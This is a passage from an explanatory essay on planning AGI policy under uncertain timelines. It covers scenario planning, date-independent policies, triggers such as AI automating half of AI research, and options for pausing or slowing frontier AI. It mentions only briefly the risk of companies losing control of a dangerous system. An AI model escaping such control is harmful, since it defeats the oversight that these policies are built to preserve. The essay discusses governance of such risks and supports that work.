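Sarma and colleagues also propose a way to plan without settling on a date. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of their report's text, and human researchers directed, fact-checked, reviewed and revised it. The report still contains at least two errors, a description of full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment and a claim, which Grace corrected in 2016, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions. People make such mistakes too, and the planning advice doesn't depend on either error.

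The framework starts with scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want officials to plan for AGI the same way, choosing scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, recommends the same approach for economic policy, testing each policy against several possible rates of technical progress.

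Next, officials sort policies by how much they depend on the date. Expertise in government, facilities for testing AI and international forums are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from an entirely new method. But strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI will be dangerous soon, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly and check them as evidence comes in.

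They then match each kind of policy to the evidence that should set its timing:

| Policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a system shows a dangerous ability, even if nobody can buy it yet | A company could misuse or lose control of it before release |
| Research, talent and computing | Continuously | The benefits take years to build up |
| Help for workers | When job losses or falling wages appear | Officials can measure these directly |

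For security and safety, they advise planning for the shorter plausible timelines. Officials can wait for evidence before paying benefits to workers, but they need to build the system beforehand because new unemployment insurance or retraining schemes take years of legislative and administrative work. If AI automated many office jobs at once, workers might also have no comparable jobs to retrain for.

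Finally, officials choose observable triggers for reassessing their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They also recommend tracking AI's results on unfamiliar reasoning problems, its effect on productivity, the cost and benefit of larger training runs, and its abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Korinek also recommends watching financial markets, since share prices and interest rates may rise if investors expect much faster growth.

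A trigger in RAND's framework obliges officials only to reconsider policy, because people find it hard to choose a threshold in advance and argue about what it means once AI reaches it. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Requiring officials to reconsider is more realistic than setting off a policy automatically, but it is also slower.

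### Objections to planning this way

Officials may notice a trigger too late. Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. If the share kept rising by about four points a month, it would pass 50% in early 2027. An agency that checked once a year could see almost no AI-led work at one review and find at the next that the trigger had already been met. The agency would also depend on the company to publish the figure and to define "led" as the agency defines "automated". Even specialists can be surprised by the pace. Matthew Rahtz, who signed *Pacing the Frontier* after three years of testing AI capabilities at Google, called it "a shock".

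Sarma and colleagues accept that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and that many of their preparations would not be finished in time. They therefore recommend starting immediately, putting the quickest measures first and tracking several indicators continuously. They also want AI companies to measure the automation of their own research in a standard way that the companies could later share.

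Governments can also prepare a response in advance and decide whether to use it when the trigger occurs. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for this kind of preparation, which it describes as an "option to buy time". The statement gives no date for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 could both sign it, because in either case the tools for slowing AI down must be built before they can be used.

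How much preparation is needed depends on the response. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasters argue that the US government could already order a temporary pause with very little setup, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Other options would let some research continue:

- Companies could have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
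- They could be allowed to use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors could estimate the danger from each company, which would have to stay below a fixed limit.

The forecasters think a limit on danger would be the best system if done well, because it would restrict companies only when that made people safer. It would also take the longest to prepare, since it needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies. A government that notices a trigger late may therefore still be able to act, but only with the crudest method.

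Governments also cannot afford to prepare fully for every scenario. Sarma and colleagues reply that governments should favor measures that work in many scenarios, and that tools built for a hard scenario often help in an easier one. For example, a laboratory that can test AI for dangerous abilities is useful on almost any timeline. But this still leaves a long list of measures, and Sarma and colleagues admit that not everything on their own research agenda can be important at once. Officials have to rank the measures, and a comparison like the one between E and L at least requires them to write down their assumptions.

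If AGI does not arrive as soon as forecast, people could also become less willing to listen to later warnings, even if the forecasts were reasonable. In the example, the government has good reason to begin its program at a 31% chance of AGI within four years, but there is a 69% chance that the four years will pass without AGI and critics will call the program a false alarm. The AI Futures Project runs a greater risk because it put 2027 in the titles of both its best-known scenario and its latest update.

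Forecasters can limit the damage by publishing probabilities instead of single years and by checking their own predictions in public, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with *AI 2027*. Officials can help by not using a date to justify a program. If they say inspectors are needed because AI can already break into well-defended computer networks, that reason will still hold in 2028 whether or not AGI has arrived.
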